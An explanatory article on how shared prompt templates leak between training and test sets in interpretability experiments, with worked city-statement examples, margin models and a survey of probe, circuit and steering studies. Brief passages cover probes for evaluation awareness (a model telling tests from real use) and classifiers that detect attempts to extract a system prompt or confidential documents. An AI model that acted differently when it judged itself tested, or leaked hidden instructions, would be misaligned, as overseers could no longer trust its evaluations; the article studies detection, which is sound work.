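# Shared prompt templates between training and test sets in interpretability experiments

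## What a held-out prompt is supposed to show

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. In large language models, which predict how a text continues, researchers study the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word or word fragment (token) of the input. A typical finding is that one direction among these numbers separates true statements from false ones, or that a handful of components carry out a particular task. Researchers derive such a finding from the model's behavior on one set of prompts, then test whether it holds on other prompts they kept back. A good score on these held-out prompts should show that the finding is more than an accident of the prompts that produced it.

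How much a score on held-out prompts shows depends on how much those prompts differ from the training prompts. In many experiments, both sets come from the same few templates.

### How researchers make templated prompts

A template is a fixed sentence frame with slots, and an entity is a name or thing that fills a slot. Marks and Tegmark (2023) built one of the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* from the single template "The city of [city] is in [country]". For each city with more than 500,000 inhabitants in a public list, they wrote one true statement, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and one false statement, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" would not be true more often than other statements.

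The running example uses 40 cities and 10 templates, including "The city of [city] is in [country]", "[City] lies in [country]" and "The country that contains [city] is [country]". Each template appears with each city twice, once with the right country and once with a wrong one, which gives 10 × 40 × 2 = 800 prompts, half of them true.

Researchers accept such monotonous text because it gives them control. Grammar and topic stay the same across true and false statements, so they cannot explain a difference between the two. The program that fills the slots also records which country is right, so the statements don't need to be labeled separately. Scoring is also easy, which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives as a reason for using indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".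 The right answer is a single token, and the names, places, objects and sentence structure vary in known ways.

Templates also yield matched counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. Marks and Tegmark took a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the claim true. They then copied activations from one run of the model into the other, one position and layer at a time, to find where the change affected the model's true-or-false answer. Two sentences picked from a newspaper would differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a single change.

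### What researchers fit and what they test

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. In the city example, the researcher runs the language model on the training statements, records the activations at each statement's full stop, and fits a set of weights that turns each record into a score for "true", leaving the language model unchanged. The researcher then checks whether the scores also sort the held-out statements correctly. Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20% and on whole datasets about other subjects.

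A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the standard recipe, described in *AutoLexSteer* (2026), researchers collect two sets of closely matched prompts, one that elicits the desired output and one that elicits the undesired output, and subtract the mean activation of the second set from that of the first. Steering then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is the resulting vector and α sets the strength. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) formed their pairs from multiple-choice questions, so that the two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end. They fitted one vector for each of seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, and measured how far it shifted the model's answers on 50 held-out questions "with the same format".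 In the city example, the vector would be the mean activation over true statements minus the mean over false ones, and the test would be whether adding it makes the model call a held-out false statement true.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a task. Fitting a circuit means choosing which components belong to it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the circuit behind indirect object identification, using prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They settled on 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another. To test this choice, they ablated the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They then measured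 faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the other heads are ablated. The full model scored the right name 3.56 logits higher than the wrong one on average (logits are the raw scores behind a model's probabilities). The circuit came within 0.46 of that difference, reaching 87% of it. Both averages were measured on the same 15 templates used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues also computed the replacement averages separately for each template, so running the circuit on a sixteenth template would require computing new ones first.

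An intervention subspace is a part of a model's activations that researchers hypothesise holds one variable of an algorithm, such as "the continent this city is on". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such a subspace. The model processes two prompts, a base and a source. The method rotates both sets of activations into a new coordinate system, overwrites a few coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back and lets the model finish. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the output changes as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with cities. If the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city", a correct swap makes the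 model answer "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should not change the answer "French".

The test score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted result. Researchers compute it on fresh data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) specifies "new intervention data", and *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports 10,000 samples for training and 1,000 for validation and testing. But a sample here is a pair of prompts, and the 800 city prompts alone make 639,200 ordered pairs, so a new pair can easily consist of two prompts that were already used in training.

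### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers fit the probe, vector, circuit or subspace to the training set. Most methods also require other choices, such as which layer to use or how strongly to steer, and researchers use the validation set to make them. The test set should influence neither the fit nor these choices, because its only purpose is to estimate how well the fitted result works on data that played no part in making it.

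Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and measured the effect on the held-out test questions, so they used the same 50 questions to help choose the layer and to report the final result. This probably did little harm, since the effect peaked at similar layers for all seven behaviours. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) is stricter and fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before evaluating any of the test answer formats.

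Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of prompts labeled correctly, and by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a test set of 80 true and 80 false city statements has 80 × 80 = 6,400 true–false pairs. If the true statement scores higher in 5,760 of them, AUROC is 0.90. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ordering. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off between "true" and "false".

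In a random split, the researcher assigns each prompt individually to the training or test set. In a grouped split, the researcher first groups prompts that share a source of similarity, then assigns each whole group to one set. With the 800 city prompts, a random split might put 640 in training and 160 in test. A split grouped by template could use 8 templates for training and 2 for testing, and one grouped by city could use 32 cities for training and 8 for testing. All three splits have the same sizes, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only the sizes.

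Huang and colleagues built grouped splits into their benchmark, whose city portion has 3,552 cities and 150 templates. One setting divides the entities 50/25/25 into training, development (validation) and test sets and uses the same templates throughout. The other divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout. Each setting therefore tests either new entities or new templates, but not both.

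### New as a string, old as a template

A test prompt that doesn't appear verbatim in the training set can still share its template, entity or task with training prompts.

The test prompt "The city of Baghdad is in China", from the random split, does not occur in training, but on average about 63 training prompts use its template and about 15 mention Baghdad. There is an 80% chance that the training set contains the true statement about Baghdad in the same wording. Grouping the split by template removes the 63 prompts but leaves other sentences about Baghdad, while grouping by city removes those sentences but leaves prompts about other cities that use the template. Under either grouping, the training and test prompts still share a task, because all 800 belong to one task family, statements that place a city in a country. "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", also from Marks and Tegmark,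 belongs to a different family.

The shared wording matters because anything that correlates with truth in a template during training also correlates with it in the test. In Marks and Tegmark's city dataset, the truth of a statement correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. A probe that detected only this log probability would do well on held-out cities, and testing more cities in the same template would not reveal the problem. When "is not in" replaces "is in", the correlation becomes −0.63, and the same probe would tend to get the answers backwards.

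### Where this fits among the kinds of leakage

Machine learning researchers use the term "leakage" when the way a dataset was assembled makes test scores too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target variable that arises from how the data was collected, sampled or pre-processed. This relationship is absent from the population the researcher makes a claim about, so performance there is usually worse. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes leakage more loosely, as evaluating a model on "the same, or similar, data as it is trained on". The word "similar" matters for templated prompts because a test prompt can differ from every training prompt and still share their template.

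Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage under three headings: no clean separation of training and test data, features that the model should not have, and a test set that does not come from the distribution of scientific interest. Shared templates fall under the last heading, as non-independence between training and test samples. One of their examples is a histopathology study that made a claim about new patients but had images of the same patients in both sets. Another is the prediction of protein function with members of the same protein family in both sets. Prompts that share a template are related in the same way as images of one patient. Kapoor and Narayanan call the general problem hard because researchers often do not know how their data depend on each other. It is easier here because the experimenter wrote the templates and chose the cities.

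Two related errors also count as poor separation between training and test sets. The first is exact duplication, where the same prompt appears in both sets, for instance because Baghdad appears twice in the list of cities. Deleting repeated strings fixes this but leaves the twin, the template and the other Baghdad sentences in place. The second is pre-processing on all the data. A researcher who centres the activations by subtracting a mean over all 800 prompts has used the test set before testing. Computing the mean on the training prompts alone fixes this, but the two sets still share templates.

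The language model's pretraining data may contain the test prompts or sentences much like them. For facts about large cities this is close to certain, and the experiment relies on it, since a model trained on no text about Baghdad could hardly represent its location. Such exposure weakens claims about what the model can do with unfamiliar material, but it affects training and test prompts alike, and no way of dividing the 800 prompts will remove it.

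Leakage is common in the sciences that use machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 version lists 20 papers from 17 fields that had found such errors, affecting 329 studies. The journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, lists 22 papers from 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, the project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 studies. The number of affected studies probably fell between the first two versions because of stricter counting. For one radiology review, the 2022 table counts all 62 studies as affected, while the running list counts 16. Non-independence appears in 11 of the running list's 41 entries. None of the 41 concerns the interpretability of language models, and Kapoor and Narayanan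 present their survey as a lower bound rather than a systematic sample, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often interpretability papers make the mistake.

Under their definition of non-independence, dependence between training and test samples is leakage unless the scientific claim is about a distribution with the same dependence. A researcher who claims only that a probe will classify more statements made from these 10 templates and 40 cities can therefore use a random split. Few papers make so narrow a claim. Most describe a truth direction or the circuit for a task. Finding out whether the score would hold under a different split requires testing on that split. Interpreting any held-out score therefore requires knowing whether it applies to new strings, new names, new wordings or new tasks.

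## How a shared template raises or lowers the test score

Sharing a template between training and test prompts usually raises the test score but can lower it, sometimes to well below chance. The effect depends on which labels (true or false, in the city example) go with which templates and entities.

A random split almost guarantees that the two sets share templates. Suppose a group contains m prompts and each prompt goes to the test set with probability f, independently of the others. All m prompts land in the test set with probability f^m and in the training set with probability (1 − f)^m. The chance that the group ends up on both sides is therefore

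1 − f^m − (1 − f)^m.

With 20% of the 800 city prompts randomly assigned to the test set (f = 0.2), the chance that all 80 prompts from one template land on the same side is about 2 in 100 million. The 20 prompts about one city end up on both sides 98.8% of the time. The smallest group (m = 2) is a true statement and its false twin, such as "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". These pairs are split only 32% of the time, but that is about 128 of the 400 pairs, enough to give 80% of the 160 test prompts a twin in the training set.

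### When the template gives away the label

Suppose the researcher had written all the true statements with five of the templates and all the false ones with the other five. A probe could then score close to 100% on a random split just by recognising templates. Templates are easy to recognise because prompts from the same template have the same words in nearly the same positions, and their activations tend to cluster together.

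Such a probe still produces scores on a new template, but they depend on which training templates the new one resembles. If the new template is used for both true and false statements, both kinds get similar scores and AUROC is about 0.5. This test works only if each held-out template carries both labels. If one held-out template is used only for true statements and another only for false ones, the probe will rank nearly all prompts from one template above those from the other, and AUROC could be close to 1 or close to 0 by chance.

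Researchers who write the templates themselves can easily avoid this mistake, but it is harder to avoid when the two classes of prompts come from different sources. This is the case in research on evaluation awareness, which studies whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test prompts often have a recognisable benchmark format, such as multiple choice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), researchers rewrote ordinary prompts into benchmark formats, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting such prompts in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect. The researchers then trained a second probe on paired prompts in which format no longer correlated with whether the prompt was a test. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted prompts and recognised every casually worded evaluation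 prompt. The activations evidently contained information closer to the intended distinction, but the first probe had relied on format.

A quick way to check for this problem is to train a classifier on the text alone. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports this check on 400 prompts from an evaluation-awareness dataset. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a prompt and not their order, reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone and 0.515 with randomly shuffled labels. The same method also reached 0.993 on a dataset for studying refusal. When word counts separate the classes this well, a high probe score is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

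That check used a split grouped by prompt body, but the classifier still succeeded because the telltale wording occurred in many groups. A grouped split reveals reliance on a cue only if the groups differ in that cue. For example, holding out one multiple-choice template reveals little if the remaining evaluation templates are also multiple choice.

### When each template has its own label direction

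In the 800 city prompts, every template comes with 40 true and 40 false statements, so recognising the template does not help a probe guess the label. Sharing templates can still inflate the score if the direction that separates activations for true statements from those for false ones differs somewhat between templates.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real language model. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let g be the template. Then

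activation = y(μ + δ_g) + noise.

The vector μ is the true–false difference that all templates share, and δ_g is the deviation specific to template g. The deviations are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length σ². The noise is independent across prompts and has variance 1 in every coordinate. The researcher trains on G templates, with enough prompts per template that the noise averages out.

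A mean-difference probe uses half the difference between the mean true activation and the mean false activation. Under this model, the probe's direction is

w = μ + (δ_1 + … + δ_G)/G.

The probe classifies a statement as true if the dot product of w with the statement's activation is positive. The margin is the average of y times this dot product, so a larger margin means that statements lie, on average, further on the correct side. For template g, the margin is w · (μ + δ_g).

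For a new template, the deviation has an expected inner product of zero with w, so the expected margin is |μ|². If the template was in training, w contains δ_g/G, whose inner product with δ_g adds σ²/G on average, and the expected margin is |μ|² + σ²/G. The extra term comes from the part of the probe that fits the particular templates in the training set.

The standard deviation of the noise in the score is |w|, the length of w, and accuracy is Φ(margin/|w|), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In high dimensions, independent deviations are almost perpendicular to each other and to μ, so |w|² is about |μ|² + σ²/G. The table uses |μ|² = 1 and σ² = 4.

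| Training templates (G) | Margin on seen templates | Margin on new templates | Accuracy on seen templates | Accuracy on new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 99% | 67% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 92% | 76% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 88% | 80% |
| 40 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 85% | 83% |

A random split measures accuracy on templates the probe has already seen. With four templates, a probe that gets 76% on new wordings would score 92% on a random split. Adding templates lowers this score but improves the probe, so a researcher who used random splits to choose between datasets with 4 and 40 templates would pick the 4-template dataset, which produces the worse probe. Adding more cities to the same four templates would not help, because σ²/G does not depend on the number of prompts.

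The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Real templates are not independent. "[City] lies in [country]" and "[City] is located in [country]" probably share much of their deviation, so ten templates may be worth fewer than ten.
- Deviations can point against the shared direction. The model predicts nearly the same accuracy for every new template, but a cue can reverse, as log probability does in Marks and Tegmark's negated statements.
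- Templates also differ in their average activation, whatever the label. This can push all prompts from a new template to one side of the probe's cut-off, which lowers accuracy even if the probe ranks the true statements above the false ones.
- Researchers usually have limited data and often use logistic regression, which can either reduce or increase the weight on directions that vary between templates.

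*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some evidence on why a template might have its own label direction. The author, who also worked on *The Geometry of Truth*, took the city statements and their negations and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" was true. This combination is called the exclusive or (XOR) of the two features, and the model has no obvious use for it. Probes could also read the XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true".

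This second XOR works like a template deviation. It always has the same value as truth in statements without "not" and the opposite value in negated ones, so a probe trained only on statements without "not" will use both directions. In the notation above, the probe is μ + δ, but true and false negated statements differ along μ − δ, so the margin is |μ|² − |δ|². If the two directions are equally strong, accuracy on negated statements falls to 50%.

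In practice, the loss depended on which feature changed. A truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, but one trained on plain statements did considerably worse on negated ones. One explanation discussed in the post is that activations vary less along XOR directions than along ordinary feature directions, which would make |δ|² small compared with |μ|². Some template changes may therefore do little harm, but a researcher can't assume this without testing them.

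### When balanced labels count against the probe

Balancing the labels prevents a probe from using the template or the country as a shortcut. Under a random split, however, removing a true prompt from a balanced set leaves a majority of false ones. With m prompts in the set, the average label of the others is −y/(m − 1), where y = ±1 is the label of the prompt removed. The size of this average is 1/79 for a template with 80 prompts, 1/9 for a set of ten, and 1 for a pair, where the only other prompt always has the opposite label.

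Suppose we extend the margin model so that the two prompts in a pair share a component e, which has squared length τ² and reflects the city and the wording rather than the label. If one twin is in a training set of n prompts, it contributes −ye/n to the mean-difference probe, where y is now the label of the twin in the test set. The expected margin on the test twin falls from |μ|² to |μ|² − τ²/n. This drop has little effect if the label signal is strong, but if the signal is so weak that |μ|² < τ²/n, the probe gets most of these test prompts wrong.

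Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained logistic-regression probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect when a passage contradicts what the model has stored about a fact. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that creates conflicts by replacing the correct answer in a passage with another entity of the same type. Each example has a version with a conflict and a version without, so the two texts are nearly identical but have opposite labels.

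When Yen assigned individual rows to training and test, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping the two versions of each example in the same set raised it to 0.56. The 0.56 accuracy indicates that layer 8 holds little information about conflict that a linear probe can use. Reversing the first probe's answers and reporting an accuracy of 0.756 would be a mistake, because the reversed probe would mostly be matching test rows to their near-copies in the training set.

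Pair leakage also affects the choice of layer, because researchers often pick the layer with the highest held-out accuracy. It lowered accuracy at layer 8 by about 32 percentage points, but it should lower accuracy less at layers where the label signal is strong. The curve of accuracy across layers therefore reflects both how well each layer encodes the label and how similar the two versions look at that layer. Yen concluded that held-out accuracy under a leaky split is unusable for choosing a layer.

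Fixing the split was not enough to find the best layer for Yen's intended task. With examples kept together, layer 20, which the leaky split had selected, still had a higher average accuracy than layer 28, at 0.88 against 0.82. But Yen wanted to use the probe on a task in which the model breaks a biography containing an altered year into individual claims. The probe had to distinguish claims that restored the original year from claims that copied the altered one, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 but only 0.63 at layer 20. A clean split of NQ-Swap measures performance on new NQ-Swap examples, and the best layer for those may not be the best for another task. Even the 0.98 should be treated with caution, because 95% of random directions at layer 28 scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims.

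The same effect can occur in larger sets, where it is less obvious. The XOR post also reports results for probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, whose activations should contain no usable information about truth. Some of these probes scored below 50%, and a reader asked why, since a probe that learns nothing should score about 50%.

The discussion concluded that an uneven split of the statements about each country could explain the result. Suppose the data contain ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set gets most of the true ones, the probe learns to call statements about India true. The statements about India left for the test are then mostly false, so the probe gets most of them wrong. The experiment had 1,500 city statements and 1,500 negations, with 80% of each in training, and each activation had 5,120 coordinates. The author agreed that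 the training and test sets were not independent, and said people split small datasets this way all the time.

A commenter proposed drawing both sets with replacement from the full data, for instance 500 training and 100 test statements from each half, so that the training set no longer determines what is left for the test. The commenter accepted that some statements would appear in both sets. With 500 draws from 1,500 statements, about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set, and a probe that memorises its training data would get them right. This replaces a downward bias with an upward one, which is acceptable for checking whether scores below 50% disappear but poor for estimating how well a probe works. The author instead repeated the experiment with a different dataset of 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that a larger dataset would not produce such low scores.

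Keeping each balanced set together avoids both biases. NQ-Swap should therefore be split by example. Splitting by template works well for the city prompts because each city then appears equally often in true and false training statements. Splitting by city also keeps twins together, but it can still leave the statements about a country unbalanced. If Mumbai is in the test set, its true statements about India are missing from training, so the remaining statements about India are more often false.

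Test scores can be biased even when the labels are balanced overall. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied a method that trains on all samples but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every sample. Leaving out the test sample shifts the average training label slightly away from that sample's label. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions follow the average training label less closely, both averaged 0.48.

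Austin and colleagues also showed that this bias affects the choice of settings. Strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small, makes predictions stay closer to the average label. On random data, AUROC was 0 with strong regularisation and 0.48 with the weakest setting, so a researcher who tunes a classifier by this score will tend to choose too little regularisation. The proposed correction removes a random training sample with the opposite label for each test sample. This restores the overall balance but can leave the test prompt's twin in training. Always removing the twin would also solve the problem of pairs.

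In the 800 city prompts, shared templates can raise the test score while twins lower it. Under a random split, the two effects may partly cancel. A researcher who separates only the twins might see the score rise and conclude that the original split was too strict, even though the shared templates still inflate the score.

### Probe capacity, activation dimension and control tasks

The size of these biases depends on how much a probe can memorise. A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation. If there are no more training prompts than coordinates, and the activations are linearly independent, some set of weights will fit any labels, even random ones. The XOR experiments had 2,400 training statements and 5,120 coordinates, so a perfect training score would have meant very little. The same is true of 640 city prompts in a model of that size. Such a probe can fit peculiarities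 of every template and every city in the training set.

Dimension also affects the penalty from twins, which tends to be larger with many coordinates and few training prompts. If the component that twins share has variance 1 in each of 5,120 coordinates, then τ² is about 5,120. With 2,400 training prompts, τ²/n is about 2.1, more than double the label signal of |μ|² = 1 assumed in the table. Real activations don't vary equally in all coordinates, so the actual penalty may be much smaller.

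Using a simpler probe reduces memorisation but doesn't remove cues that correlate with the label. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes that a probe on 1,024 coordinates could combine separate directions for length, topic and format. In its comparison of reasoning prompts with factual-recall prompts, probes restricted to a single direction matched the full probe's accuracy and AUROC to four decimal places. This is evidence that the full probe did not need several directions, but the single direction could still reflect topic or format, because a difference of means includes every feature whose average differs between the two classes. The probe in the table also uses only one direction, and it still gains 16 percentage points from sharing four templates.

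Control tasks are the best-known check on probe capacity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on reads this information from the activations or memorises each word's label. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

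On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could memorise far more. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6%, while its real accuracy fell only to 97.2%.

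The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which could explain its small advantage in accuracy. Choosing a layer by accuracy can therefore favour layers where memorising entities is easy.

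In the city example, the equivalent control task would give each city a random label that applies to all 20 of its prompts. A high control score under a random split would show that the probe can memorise cities, but the score can only be high if the same cities are in both sets. As Hewitt and Liang note, the highest possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Holding out whole cities removes the problem that this control task is meant to detect, and any probe will then have a control score of about 50%.

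Control tasks are less useful for detecting shared templates. In the earlier dataset, where five templates are always true and five are always false, a probe could score almost 100% by recognising the templates and still do poorly on random city labels. Its selectivity would be high even though it wasn't detecting truth. Assigning the random labels to templates instead of cities wouldn't help much, because a linear probe with thousands of coordinates can probably learn any labeling of ten templates. The control score would then be close to 100% whether or not the real score depended on template recognition.

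Control tasks also don't detect the effect of splitting twins, a true and a false prompt about the same city, between the training and test sets. Recognising the city lowers a probe's test score in that case because the twins have opposite labels. It raises the score on a control task, which gives all prompts about a city the same label. A researcher could therefore get a reassuring control score and still underestimate the probe.

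Later work criticised control tasks for other reasons. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random word labels do not resemble natural language and that the best possible model for them is a pure memoriser. This criticism is fair if the aim is to measure linguistic knowledge, but it matters less if the aim is to measure how much a probe could gain from repeated words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting the language model scored 74.48% on a control task. It would have ranked as the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether a control score reflects only the probe's capacity, and not information in the representation.

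The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends control tasks as a baseline for probes. It describes them as assigning "random labels to inputs" but doesn't say that all prompts in a group must get the same label. Shared labels are needed to measure how much the probe can gain from recognising the group. If every prompt gets its own random label, the probe can learn nothing that carries over to the test set. The expected control score is then 50% for two equally common labels, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

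Researchers can use control tasks alongside a grouped split. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on activations from the reasoning text that models write before answering a question. They kept all activations for a question on the same side of each split because activations from the same reasoning text are strongly correlated. This keeps questions the probe has already seen from inflating its test score. They also ran control tasks, which help to show what else the probe could have learned.

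## Deciding what to hold out: templates, entities, pairs or tasks

What to hold out depends on the claim. To show that a truth probe works for new cities, a researcher has to hold out some cities from training, and to show that it works for other wordings, they have to hold out some wordings. More generally, the test prompts should differ from the training prompts in the same ways as the prompts the claim covers.

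Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) prove a version of this rule in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into several parts, test on each part after training on the others, and average the errors. Even if the observations aren't independent, this average is an unbiased estimate of the error in use as long as the training and test data have the same joint distribution in cross-validation as in use. A random split therefore gives an unbiased estimate if new observations will come from the same clusters as the training data, but generally a biased one if they will come from new clusters. For prompts, a cluster can be a template, a city or any other source of similarity, so the researcher has to decide which of these will be new in use.

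### Six units and the claims they support

The table lists the units from narrow to broad, with the claim that a good test score supports.

| Unit kept on one side | City example | Claim it supports | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | The true and false statements about one city in one template | The probe works on new combinations of these cities and templates | New cities or new templates |
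| Question | All of a model's answers to "Which country is Baghdad in?" | It works on new questions of this kind | Answers that name new entities |
| Entity | All 20 statements about Baghdad | It works on new cities in these wordings | New wordings |
| Template | All 80 statements from "[City] lies in [country]" | It works in new wordings about these cities | New cities |
| Dataset | All city statements from another research group | It works on material from another source | Other tasks, and the cause of any drop |
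| Task family | All statements that place a city in a country | It reads truth in other kinds of statement too | Families unlike those tested |

Matched pairs are the smallest unit to hold out, as in Yen's corrected split of NQ-Swap. In the city example, a researcher could randomly assign 320 of the 400 pairs to training and 80 to the test. Nearly every test pair would still use a city and a template that also appear in training.

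Splitting by question makes sense when one question produces many records, such as several sampled answers. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer contained an invented identifier. The identifiers are codes from two public catalogues, one of cyberattack techniques and one of software weaknesses. The model answered each prompt six times, and they kept all six answers on the same side of the split.

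Holding out prompts supports a claim about new prompts, but different prompts can lead the model to name the same identifiers. In a follow-up analysis, Li and colleagues used one template to turn each identifier into a statement that it exists in the catalogue. The 10,168 statements contained only 870 distinct texts. About 93% to 94% of the test statements had an exact copy in the training set, although no prompt appeared in both sets.

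An entity split, such as the one in RAVEL that divides the cities, supports a claim about new entities. The researcher has to decide which slot to hold out. If Baghdad is in the test set and Basra is in the training set, the probe has still been trained on statements containing "Iraq". Holding out countries as well takes more care, because a false statement such as "Baghdad is in China" can pair a held-out city with a country from the training set. One solution is to draw the wrong countries for held-out cities only from held-out countries. The held-out entities must also resemble those the claim covers. Marks and Tegmark used cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, so holding out some of them provides no evidence about villages.

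For circuits, the template is often the right unit to hold out. If Wang and colleagues had held out three of their 15 templates for indirect object identification, the score on those three would have supported a claim about new wordings, but not about the same task in ordinary prose. Templates that paraphrase each other, such as "lies in" and "is located in", should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test wording is barely new.

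Holding out a dataset changes topic, style and source together. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect requests that try to extract confidential text from a model, either an application's hidden instructions (its system prompt) or documents retrieved to help answer a question. The classifiers use the probabilities the model assigns to certain tokens, not its activations, but the choice of split raises the same issues. For retrieved documents, they trained on encyclopaedia and financial text and tested on emails, biomedical documents and scientific claims. With familiar kinds of attack, their main classifier reached AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.998 across 11 models, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one source of documents. A low score would have been hard to interpret, because the change in topic, style or source could have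 caused it.

The broadest unit to hold out is the task family. Zhang and colleagues separated requests to reproduce confidential text word for word from requests to reveal its meaning, for example by translating it. Their main classifier, trained on the word-for-word requests, averaged 0.939 on requests for meaning when both the attacks and the confidential text were new. A second classifier, trained on requests for meaning, averaged 0.995 on the same test. The change of task therefore lowered the average by about 0.056, and the rest of the gap from a perfect score reflects how hard the new task is. The researchers needed the second classifier to separate these two effects. Both tasks still involve extracting confidential text, so a claim about a general truth direction would need families that differ more, such as city locations and Spanish translations.

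### Holding out templates and entities together

A split by city or by template tests new cities or new wordings, but not both. To test both, a researcher needs a crossed hold-out, in which each test prompt combines a template and an entity (here, a city) that are both absent from training.

The city prompts combine 10 templates with 40 cities, which gives 400 combinations. If the researcher holds out 2 templates and 8 cities, 8 × 32 = 256 combinations are left for training. Of the rest, 2 × 8 = 16 have both a new template and a new city, 8 × 8 = 64 are new only in city, and 2 × 32 = 64 are new only in template. With two statements per combination, that makes 512 training prompts and test sets of 32, 128 and 128. To measure performance on familiar templates and cities as well, the researcher also has to keep some of the 256 combinations out of training, perhaps a fifth.

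Extending the earlier margin model shows what the four scores measure. Each city c now has its own deviation γ_c from the shared label direction, just as each template g has a deviation δ_g:

activation = y(μ + δ_g + γ_c) + noise.

The city deviations are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length ρ². If G templates and C cities appear about equally often in training, the probe's direction is μ plus the average template deviation and the average city deviation. The expected margin on familiar templates and cities is

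|μ|² + σ²/G + ρ²/C.

Testing on a new template removes the σ²/G term, and testing on a new city removes ρ²/C. The values in the table are again only illustrative, with |μ|² = 1, σ² = ρ² = 4, G = 8 and C = 32.

| Test prompts | Combinations | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar template, familiar city | Part of the 256 | 1.625 | 90% |
| Familiar template, new city | 64 | 1.5 | 88% |
| New template, familiar city | 64 | 1.125 | 81% |
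| New template, new city | 16 | 1.0 | 78% |

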